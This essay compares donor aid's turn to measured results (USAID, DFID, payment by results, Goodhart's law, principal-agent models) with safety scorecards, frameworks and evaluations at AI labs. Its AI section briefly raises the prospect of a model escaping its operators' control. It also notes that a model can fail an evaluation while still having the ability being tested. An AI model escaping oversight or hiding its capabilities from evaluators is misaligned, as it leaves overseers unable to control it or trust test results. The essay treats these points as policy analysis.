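# What the Aid Sector's Turn to Measurable Results Teaches About Safety Metrics at AI Labs

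## What is results-based aid, and what are safety metrics at AI labs?

Results-based aid is development assistance that donors manage, justify or pay for according to measured results, such as the number of children who finish primary school. The practice spread through donor governments and international agencies from the 1990s on. Safety metrics at AI labs are the scores, grades, thresholds and targets that people use to judge how safely a company develops artificial intelligence, or how safely its models behave. Most are only a few years old. The two practices developed separately, but both respond to the same difficulty. The people who pay for the work, or who would suffer if it went wrong, are too far from it to see whether it is succeeding, so they rely on numbers instead.

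### What a donor capital can see

British taxpayers will probably notice if their local hospital gets worse, and can vote accordingly. But they can't see whether a clinic in northern Uganda has improved, and the clinic's patients can't vote in Britain. Ministers and legislators who fund aid therefore rely on reports from their aid agency, whose headquarters relies on field staff and contractors.

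How much this matters depends on the task. Honig (2020), in *Actually Navigating by Judgment*, a policy paper on how aid agencies manage their projects, contrasts building a road with building a justice system. An inspector can check that a road exists. Whether a country's courts have become fairer is much harder to establish, from near or far. The agencies know this about themselves. Honig reproduces a 2013 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which every agency that answered reported some difficulty in choosing indicators that measure results at the right level. (An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for a goal which nobody can observe directly.)

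One of Honig's cases is a project that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran from 2004 to 2010 to help South African municipalities plan, budget and control corruption. Aid officials describe such a project as a chain of inputs, outputs and outcomes. Here the inputs were money, trainers and classrooms, the output was the number of municipal staff trained, and the intended outcome was that towns would keep better accounts and spend their money properly. USAID chose an indicator that measured the output. It defined success as training all staff in the finance department and the municipal secretariat, and in practice the project counted the people who came.

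Honig told Chadwick (2018) in *Q&A*, an interview for the development news site Devex, that USAID headquarters knew how far the trainers drove, how much they spent on food and even the dimensions of the classrooms, but not whether anyone had learned anything. The project delivered all its sessions and was officially recorded as a success, but its own deputy head told Honig that it "might not have made the most dent or impact". Honig repeatedly had to remind people in the municipalities that the project had existed.

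Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) ran a project of almost the same size in the same broad area, with nearly the same goals. It placed advisers in the municipalities for long stays, let them write their own workplans and had them report on their own progress. This gave DFID little control, and Honig compares it to letting students set, sit and mark their own exam. Yet local people remembered their adviser, and DFID's assessment found uneven results, with some municipalities doing very well. Honig judges this the more successful project, though anyone comparing the two official files might well have concluded the opposite. He relied on documents and 35 interviews and had no common measure of how well the municipalities were run afterwards, so his evidence is better for showing what USAID's reports missed than for showing how much the two projects' results differed.

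Counts sometimes match an aid project's goal more closely. In another of Honig's South African cases, USAID paid for antiretroviral drugs for pregnant women, to keep HIV from passing to their children. The agency counted everything, and Honig told Chadwick that this worked much better than relying on judgement would have. Getting the drugs to the women was most of the job, so the counts were a good measure of progress.

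### The turn to numbers

Aid agencies collect numbers partly because the legislators, boards or funders whose continuing approval they need want to see them. Together, these bodies make up an agency's authorising environment. Honig argues that numbers help agencies win this approval, and that agencies will therefore manage by numbers even where they doubt it helps their projects. One World Bank executive director told him that setting targets did not bring the results the director wanted, but that there was no other way to steer.

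The U.S. Congress turned the demand for figures into law with the *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*. Legislators complained that waste was undermining public confidence in government. They required federal agencies to write annual plans with performance goals in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form" and to report each year on whether they had met them. Most agencies had never had a statutory duty of this kind before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*.

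The act distinguishes output measures, which record activity or effort, from outcome measures, which assess results against the programme's intended purpose. President Bill Clinton blurred the two at the signing. In remarks printed in *Hold All Federal Employees Accountable for Results*, a guide to government reform, he regretted that officials thought so much about inputs and so little about "output", which he explained as "does this work, is it changing people's lives for the better?" Under the act's definitions, that is an outcome. USAID's practice was more consequential. It reported an output, the number of people trained, to Congress as evidence of success, as Honig describes in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*. The law did not strictly require a number for everything. Where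 a numerical goal was not feasible, the White House budget office could let an agency describe in words what a minimally effective programme and a successful one would look like.

Aid donors also had their own reason to want targets. After the Cold War, their budgets were shrinking as a share of national income, and development ministers were increasingly marginal. *The Making of the Millennium Development Goals* (Hulme, 2007) describes how a group of donors meeting in Paris in the mid-1990s asked their staff to list what recent United Nations summits had promised. The officials were used to drawing up targets because their governments had adopted results-based management, which means running an organisation by setting measurable targets and reporting progress against them. The list grew into seven goals, which the donors published in 1996. The document could include human rights and democracy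 as "qualitative factors", but a goal had to be narrower and measurable. The seven goals fed into the Millennium Development Goals, the global targets for reducing poverty that followed the UN's Millennium Summit of 2000. In explaining the goals, Hulme gives as much weight to the idea of human development as to results-based management. Human development holds that health, education and people's other capabilities matter in their own right and not only as a means to economic growth.

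In March 2005 ministers from rich and poor countries signed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness (OECD, 2005). It committed both sides to "managing for results", which meant focusing aid on the results they wanted and using information to make better decisions. The signatories agreed on 12 indicators of their own conduct, with targets for 2010. These covered donors as well as recipients, and one concerned duplicate visits by donor missions. Donors also promised not to ask for performance indicators that were inconsistent with a recipient country's own strategy.

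Valters and Whitty (2017), in *The politics of the results agenda in DFID*, interviewed more than 60 people, including former ministers, about the department's first 20 years. In its early years, DFID worked towards poverty targets that it shared with other countries and avoided claiming credit for national progress. This became harder to defend after 2007. The government had promised to raise aid to 0.7 per cent of national income, the financial crisis was cutting into public support, and officials felt they lacked the evidence to justify the spending. They had reviewers check whether a project had delivered its planned outputs, instead of whether it was on track to reach its outcome.

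Andrew Mitchell, who took over DFID in May 2010, went further and made results the centre of aid policy. Country offices had to bid for money according to the results they thought they could achieve. Valters and Whitty find the reforms politically understandable and credit them with making DFID more focused on what it could achieve. But they object that the system drew attention to short-term, narrow project results and rested on the false belief that planners could know in advance what a project would achieve.

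### Managing by results and paying by results

Under results-based management, a project that misses its target has to explain why, but it has usually received its money already. Payment by results is stricter. DFID's strategy for it, *Sharpening incentives to perform* (2014), defines it as any programme that pays after the recipient achieves pre-agreed results, instead of paying up front for future activities. The recipient may be a government, a service provider such as a clinic, or an investor who has funded the work in the meantime. DFID used "Results Based Aid" only for payments to governments, which is narrower than the common usage.

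DFID's education programme in Rwanda is a pure example of the method. The goal was for more children to complete their schooling, and the indicator was the number who sat key grade exams. DFID paid the whole sum for this component on delivery and let the Rwandan government decide how to achieve the results. In northern Uganda, DFID paid individual health facilities for better maternal and child health figures, but it supplied essential medicines and small grants in advance because it judged that the facilities could not carry the full risk.

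Paying this way shifts risk from the donor to the recipient. It also makes payment depend on a reported figure, so the donor needs verification, a check by someone other than the party that reports. In Uganda, local government teams did this check before DFID paid. By the year to September 2013, 71 per cent of the service contracts that DFID issued centrally made some payment conditional on a verified result. This was less of a change than the figure suggests, since a "result" could be an output and the conditional part of the fee could be small. DFID itself described the evidence on whether the method improved results as still at an early stage.

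### Safety metrics at AI labs

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The public wants to know whether such a model could, for example, escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon. Outsiders cannot watch the training, and they seldom learn which internal warnings a company acted on. Even the labs cannot count the worst outcomes, because those have not happened.

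One response is the scorecard, a published comparison that grades several labs on the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes one called the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies using public documents and survey answers that the institute gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also publishes scores to two decimal places (Anthropic's is 2.66), which suggests more precision than the method can supply, because the scores are averages of expert opinion and reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

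Labs also make voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law requires. Many of these appear in a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is now in its third version, which retreats from earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse that retreat, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place.

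To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a lab runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models can carry out AI research on their own, and the Future of Life Institute considers these tests solid. Testers need skill to draw out a model's full ability, because a model can fail a badly run test and still be capable of the task. An evaluation's effect depends mostly on what the lab does with the result. The institute found no procedure at xAI for using a crossed threshold to decide whether to release a model, and it called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

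The vocabulary of aid fits these measures fairly well. A published framework or a completed evaluation is an output, like a training session. The outcome is a lower chance of serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. The institute's complaint about the frameworks resembles Honig's about USAID. The institute says five companies have published or updated fuller documents, but some of these lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

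Safety metrics also have a rough counterpart to the difference between managing by results and paying by them. A poor grade on a scorecard embarrasses a lab, while a crossed threshold can delay a product if the lab keeps to its framework, which makes the threshold more like a condition of payment. But the incentive is reversed, because a clinic in Uganda earned money by showing that it had achieved something, whereas a lab is free to proceed when its tests show that a dangerous ability is absent.

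### A link through charity evaluation

Holden Karnofsky has worked prominently on both charity evaluation and AI safety frameworks. He co-founded GiveWell in 2007, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. GiveWell studies charities and recommends a short list to donors who want to do as much good as possible. It regularly recommends malaria prevention. Its recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's staff biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. He later led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of global health work and one of the largest funders of efforts to reduce risks from AI.

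He then moved towards designing safety policy. He was an unpaid adviser to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and as a visiting scholar at Carnegie he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as the Responsible Scaling Policy. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on that policy (Fortune, 2025). *Holden Karnofsky*, his affiliate profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists the policy's design as the focus of his job. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

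This career connects AI safety only with private charity evaluation, which is different from the target-setting at USAID and DFID. None of these biographies traces any feature of Anthropic's policy to GiveWell's methods.

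## Why can rewarding a measure make the real result worse?

A donor that pays a clinic to treat patients has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The donor (the principal) wants the clinic (the agent) to do the work well but can't see how hard its staff are trying. Payment by results gives the clinic a reason to try harder even when nobody is watching.

Clist and Verschoor (2014), in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, a paper funded by UK aid, set out the simplest version. The result, y, depends on the agent's effort, a, and on luck, ε:

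y = a + ε

The agent receives a fixed sum, s, plus a bonus at rate b for each unit of the result:

w = s + by

Effort has a cost, c(a), so the agent adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the extra bonus it would earn. A higher b therefore makes the agent work harder. It also makes the agent's income depend more on luck, since a flood can ruin a clinic's figures however hard the staff work. An agent who dislikes risk will want a higher average payment to compensate. But in this version the bonus can't make the result worse, because the donor is paying for exactly what it wants.

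### Two tasks and one measure

Donors can seldom do that. For example, they want an educated workforce but pay according to how many children finish school. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The teacher can raise scores by working harder overall, or by shifting time to basic skills from whatever the tests leave out.

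Let t₁ and t₂ be the effort that the agent puts into two tasks. Together they are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the principal and cost the agent C(t₁, t₂). The principal pays a bonus on the measured performance of each task, at rates α₁ and α₂. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the best contract maximises

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the amounts of random error in the two measures. The last term is thus the cost of making the agent's income depend on luck. The principal can't dictate effort, however. The agent adds effort to each task until the extra cost equals the bonus:

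α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task.

Now suppose that nobody can measure task 2, so that α₂ is zero. As long as the agent still does some of both tasks, the best bonus on task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. The new idea is in the numerator, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how work on one task changes the cost of extra work on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task's own cost climbs. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the agent withdraws from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. So the principal should count the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

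If a bonus displaces work worth more than the measured work it adds, the best bonus is negative, even though the measured task is useful. But when doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would otherwise be, because rewarding the measured task produces more of both.

In the extreme case, an agent finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and any bonus on the measured task will draw all the effort out of the unmeasured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't measure attention to detail, and a builder with a bonus for speed would skimp on it. Commercial buyers can specify and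 monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

The argument for a fixed wage depends on people doing some work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks. If workers would otherwise do nothing, even a badly aimed bonus might be an improvement.

### An invented clinic

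Suppose a clinic's staff put in 10 units of effort, split equally between care that the donor counts, such as vaccinations, and care that it doesn't, such as explaining to parents when a fever is dangerous. Suppose also that the value of the clinic's work is the effort spent on counted care multiplied by the effort spent on uncounted care, so the value is zero if the staff neglect either kind completely. The donor then introduces a bonus for counted care. The staff work harder, but they shift most of their effort to counted care.

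| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Counted care (the indicator) | 5 | 11 |
| Uncounted care | 5 | 1 |
| Total effort | 10 | 12 |
| Value, if it is the product | 25 | 11 |
| Value, if it is the sum | 10 | 12 |

The indicator more than doubles while the value falls by more than half. The value falls because of how the effort is divided, since the same 12 units split evenly would have produced a value of 36. With 11 units of counted care and 1 of uncounted care, another unit of uncounted care would add 11 to the value and another unit of counted care would add only 1, but the bonus rewards only counted care.

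If the value were the sum of the two kinds of care, the same response to the same bonus would raise it from 10 to 12, and the donor would benefit as long as the bonus cost less than the gain. To judge whether a bonus did harm, one therefore has to know how much the counted work depends on the rest, as well as whether staff neglected something. The size of the shift also matters. If the staff had stopped at 9 and 3, the product would have been 27, slightly better than before. A donor that looks only at the indicator can't tell a good bonus from a harmful one, because the indicator is 11 whether the value is a product or a sum.

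### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

A donor might reasonably choose vaccinations as its indicator because clinics that give more of them tend to have healthier patients. But that correlation comes from clinics that weren't paid per vaccination. The usual warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Clist and Verschoor quote the popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

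As a universal law this is too strong, as Honig's antiretroviral case shows. Clist and Verschoor, drawing on work by the economist George Baker, give a more exact condition. What matters is whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the goal, and in similar proportions. In their example, two equally costly actions affect the measure, p, and the goal, y, as follows (η and ε are luck):

p = a₁ + 2a₂ + η

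y = 2a₁ + a₂ + ε

Both actions improve both the measure and the goal, so the measure looks reasonable. But an agent who earns a bonus on p will favour a₂, and the goal needs more of a₁. If each action costs half the square of the effort and nobody minds risk, the best bonus is 0.8 per unit of p. It would be 1 if the measure and the goal depended on the actions in the same way, and zero if they had no actions in common. The donor should still reward this measure, but with a smaller bonus than a perfect one.

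Goodhart's law has several variants because the correlation can break down for different reasons. One is luck alone. A donor that picks the clinics with the best figures will pick some that merely had a good year and will probably do worse the next. Another is a mistake about causes. Clist and Dercon (2014), in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, give the example of teacher absence. Unmotivated teachers may both miss class and teach badly, so punishing absence can bring teachers into the classroom without making them teach better. A correlation may also hold over the usual range and fail beyond it. At the clinic, moderate growth in counted care would have been good for patients, but extreme growth was not. Finally, people may deliberately look for ways to raise the measure that do nothing for the goal.

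The management scholar Steven Kerr described a related but simpler mistake in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that was informative until someone attached a reward to it, whereas the measure in Kerr's folly may have had little to do with the desired result from the start. USAID's attendance counts in South Africa are an example. If a donor can't find a better measure, Clist and Verschoor's main advice is to weaken the reward, since a weak incentive to do the wrong thing does less damage than a strong one.

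### Control against initiative

In these models, the agent already knows what would help and only has to be persuaded to do it. In aid, someone often has to find out what would help first. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who can each put effort into learning which of several projects is worth doing. The superior has formal authority, the right to decide, and picks the project she prefers if she knows enough. Otherwise, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate has real authority.

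Let E be the chance that the superior becomes informed, e the chance that the subordinate does, and v the benefit to the subordinate of getting the project he prefers. The subordinate works at finding out until

(1 − E)v = g′(e)

where g′(e) is the cost of a slightly better chance of learning the answer. The subordinate's knowledge only matters when the superior is uninformed. If v is 10 and E rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward for finding out falls from 8 to 2. A field officer who expects headquarters to overrule him therefore has little reason to study the district. He may also keep what he does know to himself, because if he and his superiors want different things, telling them more makes it likelier that they will overrule him.

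Delegation encourages initiative, but the subordinate may choose what suits him rather than the organisation. Delegation makes most sense when the subordinate and the organisation want similar things, or when the superior is unlikely to know better. Honig has since tested this argument on aid projects.

Measurement can also help. Aghion and Tirole list better measurement of performance among the things that increase a subordinate's initiative. In ordinary monitoring, which they distinguish from their model, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, so more checking should improve behaviour. The danger comes when headquarters uses its figures to make decisions that people in the field could have made better.

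Payment by results could protect initiative if the donor named the result and left the method to the recipient, as DFID did in Rwanda. Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*, points out that this works only if the contract really gives recipients more freedom and they use it to innovate. Such innovation is doubtful under a short contract that pays only for success, because experiments often fail at first and a recipient that loses money on each failure will probably stick to what it knows.

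### Four ways for the result to suffer

In the invented clinic, all 11 units of counted care were genuine, so an auditor who checked the vaccination register would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from neglecting unmeasured work. Something similar may have happened in a randomised trial in China that Clist describes. Some schools received a reward for reducing anaemia, while others received information and a block grant. Anaemia fell in both groups, but healthy children in the rewarded schools got lower test scores. The researchers suspected that school feeding had taken time from teaching.

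Gaming means raising the indicator in ways that don't advance the goal. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and dropped the scheme after discovering that they spent lunchtime tapping a single key. The count was accurate, but the extra keystrokes were useless. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. The pupils' answers were correct, but the scores no longer showed what they had learned.

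In misreporting, the figure is false, as when a clinic records vaccinations it never gave. Clist cites evidence that governments over-reported vaccinations after Gavi, an international vaccine fund, began paying for them. A checker with an independent source for comparison can catch misreporting, but can do little about neglect, because in that case the reported figures are true.

The loss of local knowledge is even harder to detect. A nurse who neglects malaria patients to meet a vaccination target at least knows what she is leaving undone. If headquarters has already decided what the clinic will do, or the contract specifies it, she may never investigate whether malaria, dirty water or something else is making people ill, and there will be no record of the better plan she might have proposed.

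Clist and Verschoor think that neglect and similar distortions are probably more widespread than gaming, which attracts attention because it is morally dubious. This is plausible, since distortion doesn't require dishonesty, but their examples can't show how common either is.

Professional standards limit the damage. A health worker with a bonus for tuberculosis vaccinations will probably still treat malaria to some basic standard. But money can weaken the motives that support such standards. When day-care centres in Israel introduced small fines for late pick-up, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Clist and Verschoor note that most of this research concerns individuals and may not apply to ministries or large charities.

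### When should rewards help?

Economic theory most strongly supports rewards when the donor can't observe effort but can observe a result that responds to the right actions. It also helps if the measured and unmeasured tasks support each other, or if an organisation can give them to different people. Even an imperfect measure may be worth rewarding if agents are doing very little, as in Indian schools where many teachers don't turn up, because there is less unmeasured effort to lose.

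*Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018) groups the conditions by measure, agent and principal. *Payment‐by‐results for health interventions in low‐ and middle‐income countries* (Duvendack, 2022) later used the same framework to review 81 studies. Most of the framework's questions could also apply to a safety metric at an AI lab.

| | Payment by results is more promising if |
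|---|---|
| Measure | It has a high signal-to-noise ratio |
| Measure | It is hard to game |
| Measure | The recipient has little private knowledge that would help it profit from the contract |
| Measure | Enough money depends on it to change behaviour |
| Measure | Verification is fairly simple and worth its cost |
| Agent | The recipient is not too afraid of risk or loss |
| Agent | It does not heavily favour the present over the future |
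| Agent | It has a good deal of control over the measure |
| Agent | It does not already share the donor's priorities |
| Principal | The donor can commit itself for long enough |
| Principal | It can enforce the contract, which includes withholding money |

A high signal-to-noise ratio means that the measure reflects the recipient's effort much more than luck. With a low ratio, the donor would often punish bad luck and reward good luck, and the recipient would have less reason to make an effort. Clist and Dercon correctly ask for a high ratio. The 2018 preprint mistakenly lists a "low" ratio as a requirement in its version of this table, although its own text treats a low ratio as a sign of a poor measure.

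Some of the conditions conflict. A recipient has more control over how many teachers it trains than over how much the country's children learn, so the output is a less noisy measure of its work. But the output is also further from the goal, which leaves more room for neglect and gaming. Paying for the outcome leaves less room for both but makes the payment depend more on luck. A donor therefore can't simply choose the measure that is least subject to luck.

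The size of the reward needs a similar compromise. Clist argues in *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes* that large incentives should be tied only to a good measure. If the measure is only fair, he would keep the rewards small and use them to draw attention to a specific bottleneck in an otherwise well-designed project. Large rewards require an excellent measure, a long contract and real freedom for the recipient.

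The Center for Global Development, a think tank that promotes payment by results, has proposed a less demanding list with only two criteria, a good measure of progress and a credible way to verify it. Its *12 Principles for Payment by Results (PbR) in the Real World*, a reply to Clist and Dercon, agreed with much of their advice but questioned how well it fits the way donors give aid in practice. Clist and Verschoor call the two criteria accurate but "deceptively simple", because a measure that is good before the donor ties payment to it may not stay good afterwards.

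The condition about shared priorities is the most awkward. If a government already wants what the donor wants, a bonus adds paperwork and risk but produces little extra effort, and a plain grant would be better. But a government that doesn't care about the goal has the least reason to avoid gaming the measure or neglecting everything else. Partly for this reason, DFID favoured recipients that shared its aims in its early draft criteria, while the basic principal-agent model implies that donors should favour those that don't. Clist and Dercon consider it an open question which kind of recipient responds better in practice.

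## Did aid agencies move toward work that is easy to count?

An agency under pressure to produce numbers can move money into sectors where results are easy to count, such as vaccination, or change what its staff do within the same sectors. Either response can cause goal displacement, in which effort moves from the real goal to the indicator that stands for it. People who worked at USAID and DFID describe both responses. The evidence that counting changed the work inside projects is fairly good, but the evidence that it moved money between sectors is weaker. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm either did.

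### USAID and its overseers

In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, Natsios (2010) accuses the overseers of USAID, which he ran in the early 2000s, of "Obsessive Measurement Disorder", the belief that counting everything leads to better policy and management. These overseers, which he calls the counter-bureaucracy, include the inspectors general who audit federal agencies, the White House budget office and congressional oversight committees. In his view, the aid programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country.

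Natsios's explanation is mostly about penalties. USAID faced stiff penalties if it broke its overseers' rules, but none if its staff never discussed reform with local officials, business people and civil society groups, although he considers these discussions the central work of development. Herbert Beckington, the agency's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, criticised projects for missed deadlines and inadequate paperwork, both of which are common when local people help to run a project. Photographs once appeared of his investigators leading two senior officers away in handcuffs, and Natsios thinks this did more than any other event to push staff towards compliance. Natsios ran disaster relief for part of this period and expected trouble, since much of the work took place in civil wars, where money is hard to trace. But Beckington left it alone, and Natsios later concluded that relief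 was safe because it was popular, fast and visible, and had measurable results.

The budget seems to show the same preference. Health received about 6 per cent of American foreign aid in the 1995 fiscal year and nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID also cut its scholarships for people from developing countries, which its officers considered their most successful programme. Natsios counts 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010, though he doesn't say whether the earlier figure is annual. He blames the cuts on demands for outcome figures that scholarships couldn't produce quickly.

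These numbers aren't conclusive. Natsios gives no earlier figure for governance, so the numbers can't show that its share fell. He also mentions other reasons for health's growing share. No lobby in donor countries opposes health aid, whereas environmental groups and farm lobbies both object to agricultural aid, and governance programmes threaten powerful people in the recipient country. The period also includes the start of PEPFAR, the large American AIDS programme, which responded to an epidemic. Governments may fund health simply because it saves lives.

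Some of the burden is also older than the turn to results. Natsios quotes Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer who asked colleagues in the late 1980s how they spent their week and found that routine requirements took up almost all of it. Congress did not demand performance goals from federal agencies until several years later, so part of what Natsios describes must come from audit and procurement rules rather than targets.

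His own examples suggest that the pressure discouraged work with slow results as much as work whose results couldn't be counted. In late 2001, he asked USAID's health staff how soon a planned network of clinics in Afghanistan would show measurable results. They told him six or seven years, which disappointed him because Washington wanted results quickly. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent. Even governance could be measured over a long enough period. Researchers commissioned by USAID compared its spending on democracy between 1985 and 2005 with standard ratings of how democratic countries were. They found a positive effect, but it often took several years to appear, so an annual report would not have shown it.

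Agencies can also choose a poor indicator when a better one is available. Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010) is a commentary on the essay, written by the aid researcher Cate Rogers. One reader replied that the American malaria programme counted the bed nets it shipped and handed out, while household surveys already held much of the data needed to judge whether the programme was working. Another reader pointed out that aid agencies had not overseen themselves very well. Rogers agreed that USAID's own failures in setting targets and measuring results had helped the counter-bureaucracy to grow.

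### Targets at DFID

DFID's project plans initially contained very few numbers. One of its economists told Valters and Whitty that an internal review of its log frames had found surprisingly many in which "the only number was the page number". Log frames are the tables in which aid officials set out a project's planned inputs, outputs and outcomes. In 2009 the department replaced the old table with a spreadsheet with fields for baselines, yearly milestones and targets. Its statisticians also devised standard indicators so that headquarters could add up results from different countries.

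Budgets shifted toward countable work when Andrew Mitchell made country offices bid for them, an arrangement he described as an internal market. He said the Ethiopia office might ask the Rwanda office how it got girls into school for £40 a year when Ethiopia couldn't get below £60. That comparison is useful for school places, but there is no obvious equivalent for a justice ministry. Alan Winters, DFID's chief economist until 2011, recalled that colleagues in governance and social policy "felt they were being squeezed out" because they couldn't produce hard numbers.

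Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), found similar pressure inside projects. Its 2015 review, *DFID's approach to delivering impact*, drew on 44 earlier reports and found that DFID's headline targets depended heavily on what it could count and credit to British support. Most measured outputs. For example, DFID aimed to reach 20 million young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women through nutrition programmes, but it counted a child as "reached" after a single deworming tablet. Organisations that ran projects for DFID often told ICAI they felt under pressure to deliver impressive numbers of beneficiaries instead of lasting impact. Some said they had to cover a wider area and work less thoroughly.

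DFID kept governance on its list of targets, but in a form it could count. It promised to support 40 million people "to have choice and control over their own development", and by 2013–14 it had reported supporting 85.8 million. ICAI called this indicator extremely vague. A sector can thus stay in the programme while staff look for something in it to count.

DFID also took on work that an agency seeking easy numbers would have avoided. It committed 30 per cent of the aid budget to fragile states, where weak institutions or conflict make results harder to achieve and measure. Fragile states made up 21 of its 28 priority countries. Some targets also helped neglected work. Nutrition staff valued having their results regularly reported to the minister, and staff told ICAI that they no longer had to argue for including women and girls in their programmes.

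The shared poverty targets of DFID's early years had also steered British aid towards basic health and schooling, where results can be counted. But Clare Short, the department's first minister, told Valters and Whitty that a country's progress was the important result, and that people could examine DFID's part in it within that framework. The later targets were for results that DFID could claim as its own.

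If Britain paid 2 per cent of a government's education budget, DFID counted 2 per cent of the children in school among its results. DFID's work in the Pakistani province of Punjab aimed partly to persuade the government to spend more on education. The government did, so Britain's share of the budget fell and DFID had to revise its results downwards. An official who cared only about the indicator would have wanted the persuasion to fail.

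The demand for attributable results also made it harder to defend budget support, which is money paid into a government's general funds. Budget support made up more than a quarter of DFID's country spending in 2007–08, but DFID ended general budget support in 2015. Measurement was probably only part of the reason, since Valters and Whitty also describe a series of political scandals over budget support, including state violence in Ethiopia and concerns about economic management in Malawi. They add that Sweden's aid agency went through similar results reforms at around the same time as USAID and DFID.

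The best-known critics of these reforms belonged to the Big Push Forward, a group of academics and aid workers that Whitty helped to convene. One of them, Rosalind Eyben, objected to DFID's boast in 2012 that it had secured schooling for 11 million children, because it left out everyone else who had helped them get to school. In the introduction to the group's book, *The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development*, Roche draws attention to the results agenda's effects on work aimed at transformational change. But the group also found that many aid workers negotiated over the new rules or quietly got round them to continue work they believed in. If so, official documents may exaggerate how much the work changed.

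### What insiders can and can't establish

Testimony is good evidence about the pressure on agency staff, because a former head of USAID knows which failures got his staff into trouble and a DFID adviser knows what her managers asked about. The evidence is stronger because people in two countries with quite different political systems gave similar accounts, including some, like Winters, whose own profession gained influence from the reforms.

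This testimony is much weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Natsios can't observe an American aid budget without the counter-bureaucracy, and he had reasons to resent it. The DFID staff who lost influence had reasons to think the department had made a mistake. In Whitty's small survey of people working under results systems, managers may have liked the systems, but those who had to comply were sceptical. Neither group was in a good position to judge whether projects had become better or worse on average. A better test would be to compare agencies or officials who faced different pressures.

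### Ugandan officials and donor projects

The multitask model predicts that people will shift effort from unrewarded to rewarded work. Nagawa (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, looked for this shift among civil servants in Uganda, where most aid to the public sector pays for separate projects that officials carry out alongside their normal duties. She interviewed 64 officials and then surveyed 559 others in six ministries.

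A mid-level official who earns about $370 a month may receive $650 from a project for each night abroad. One interviewee said that when a project meeting clashed with a departmental one, he would choose the project because "it is the one which has money".

In an experiment within the survey, each official chose one project from each of several imaginary pairs. Nagawa randomly varied who funded the project, how large an allowance it paid, how easily the official could change it and who had set its priorities. She also asked how many extra hours the official would work on the chosen project each day, and how many hours they would take from ordinary government work.

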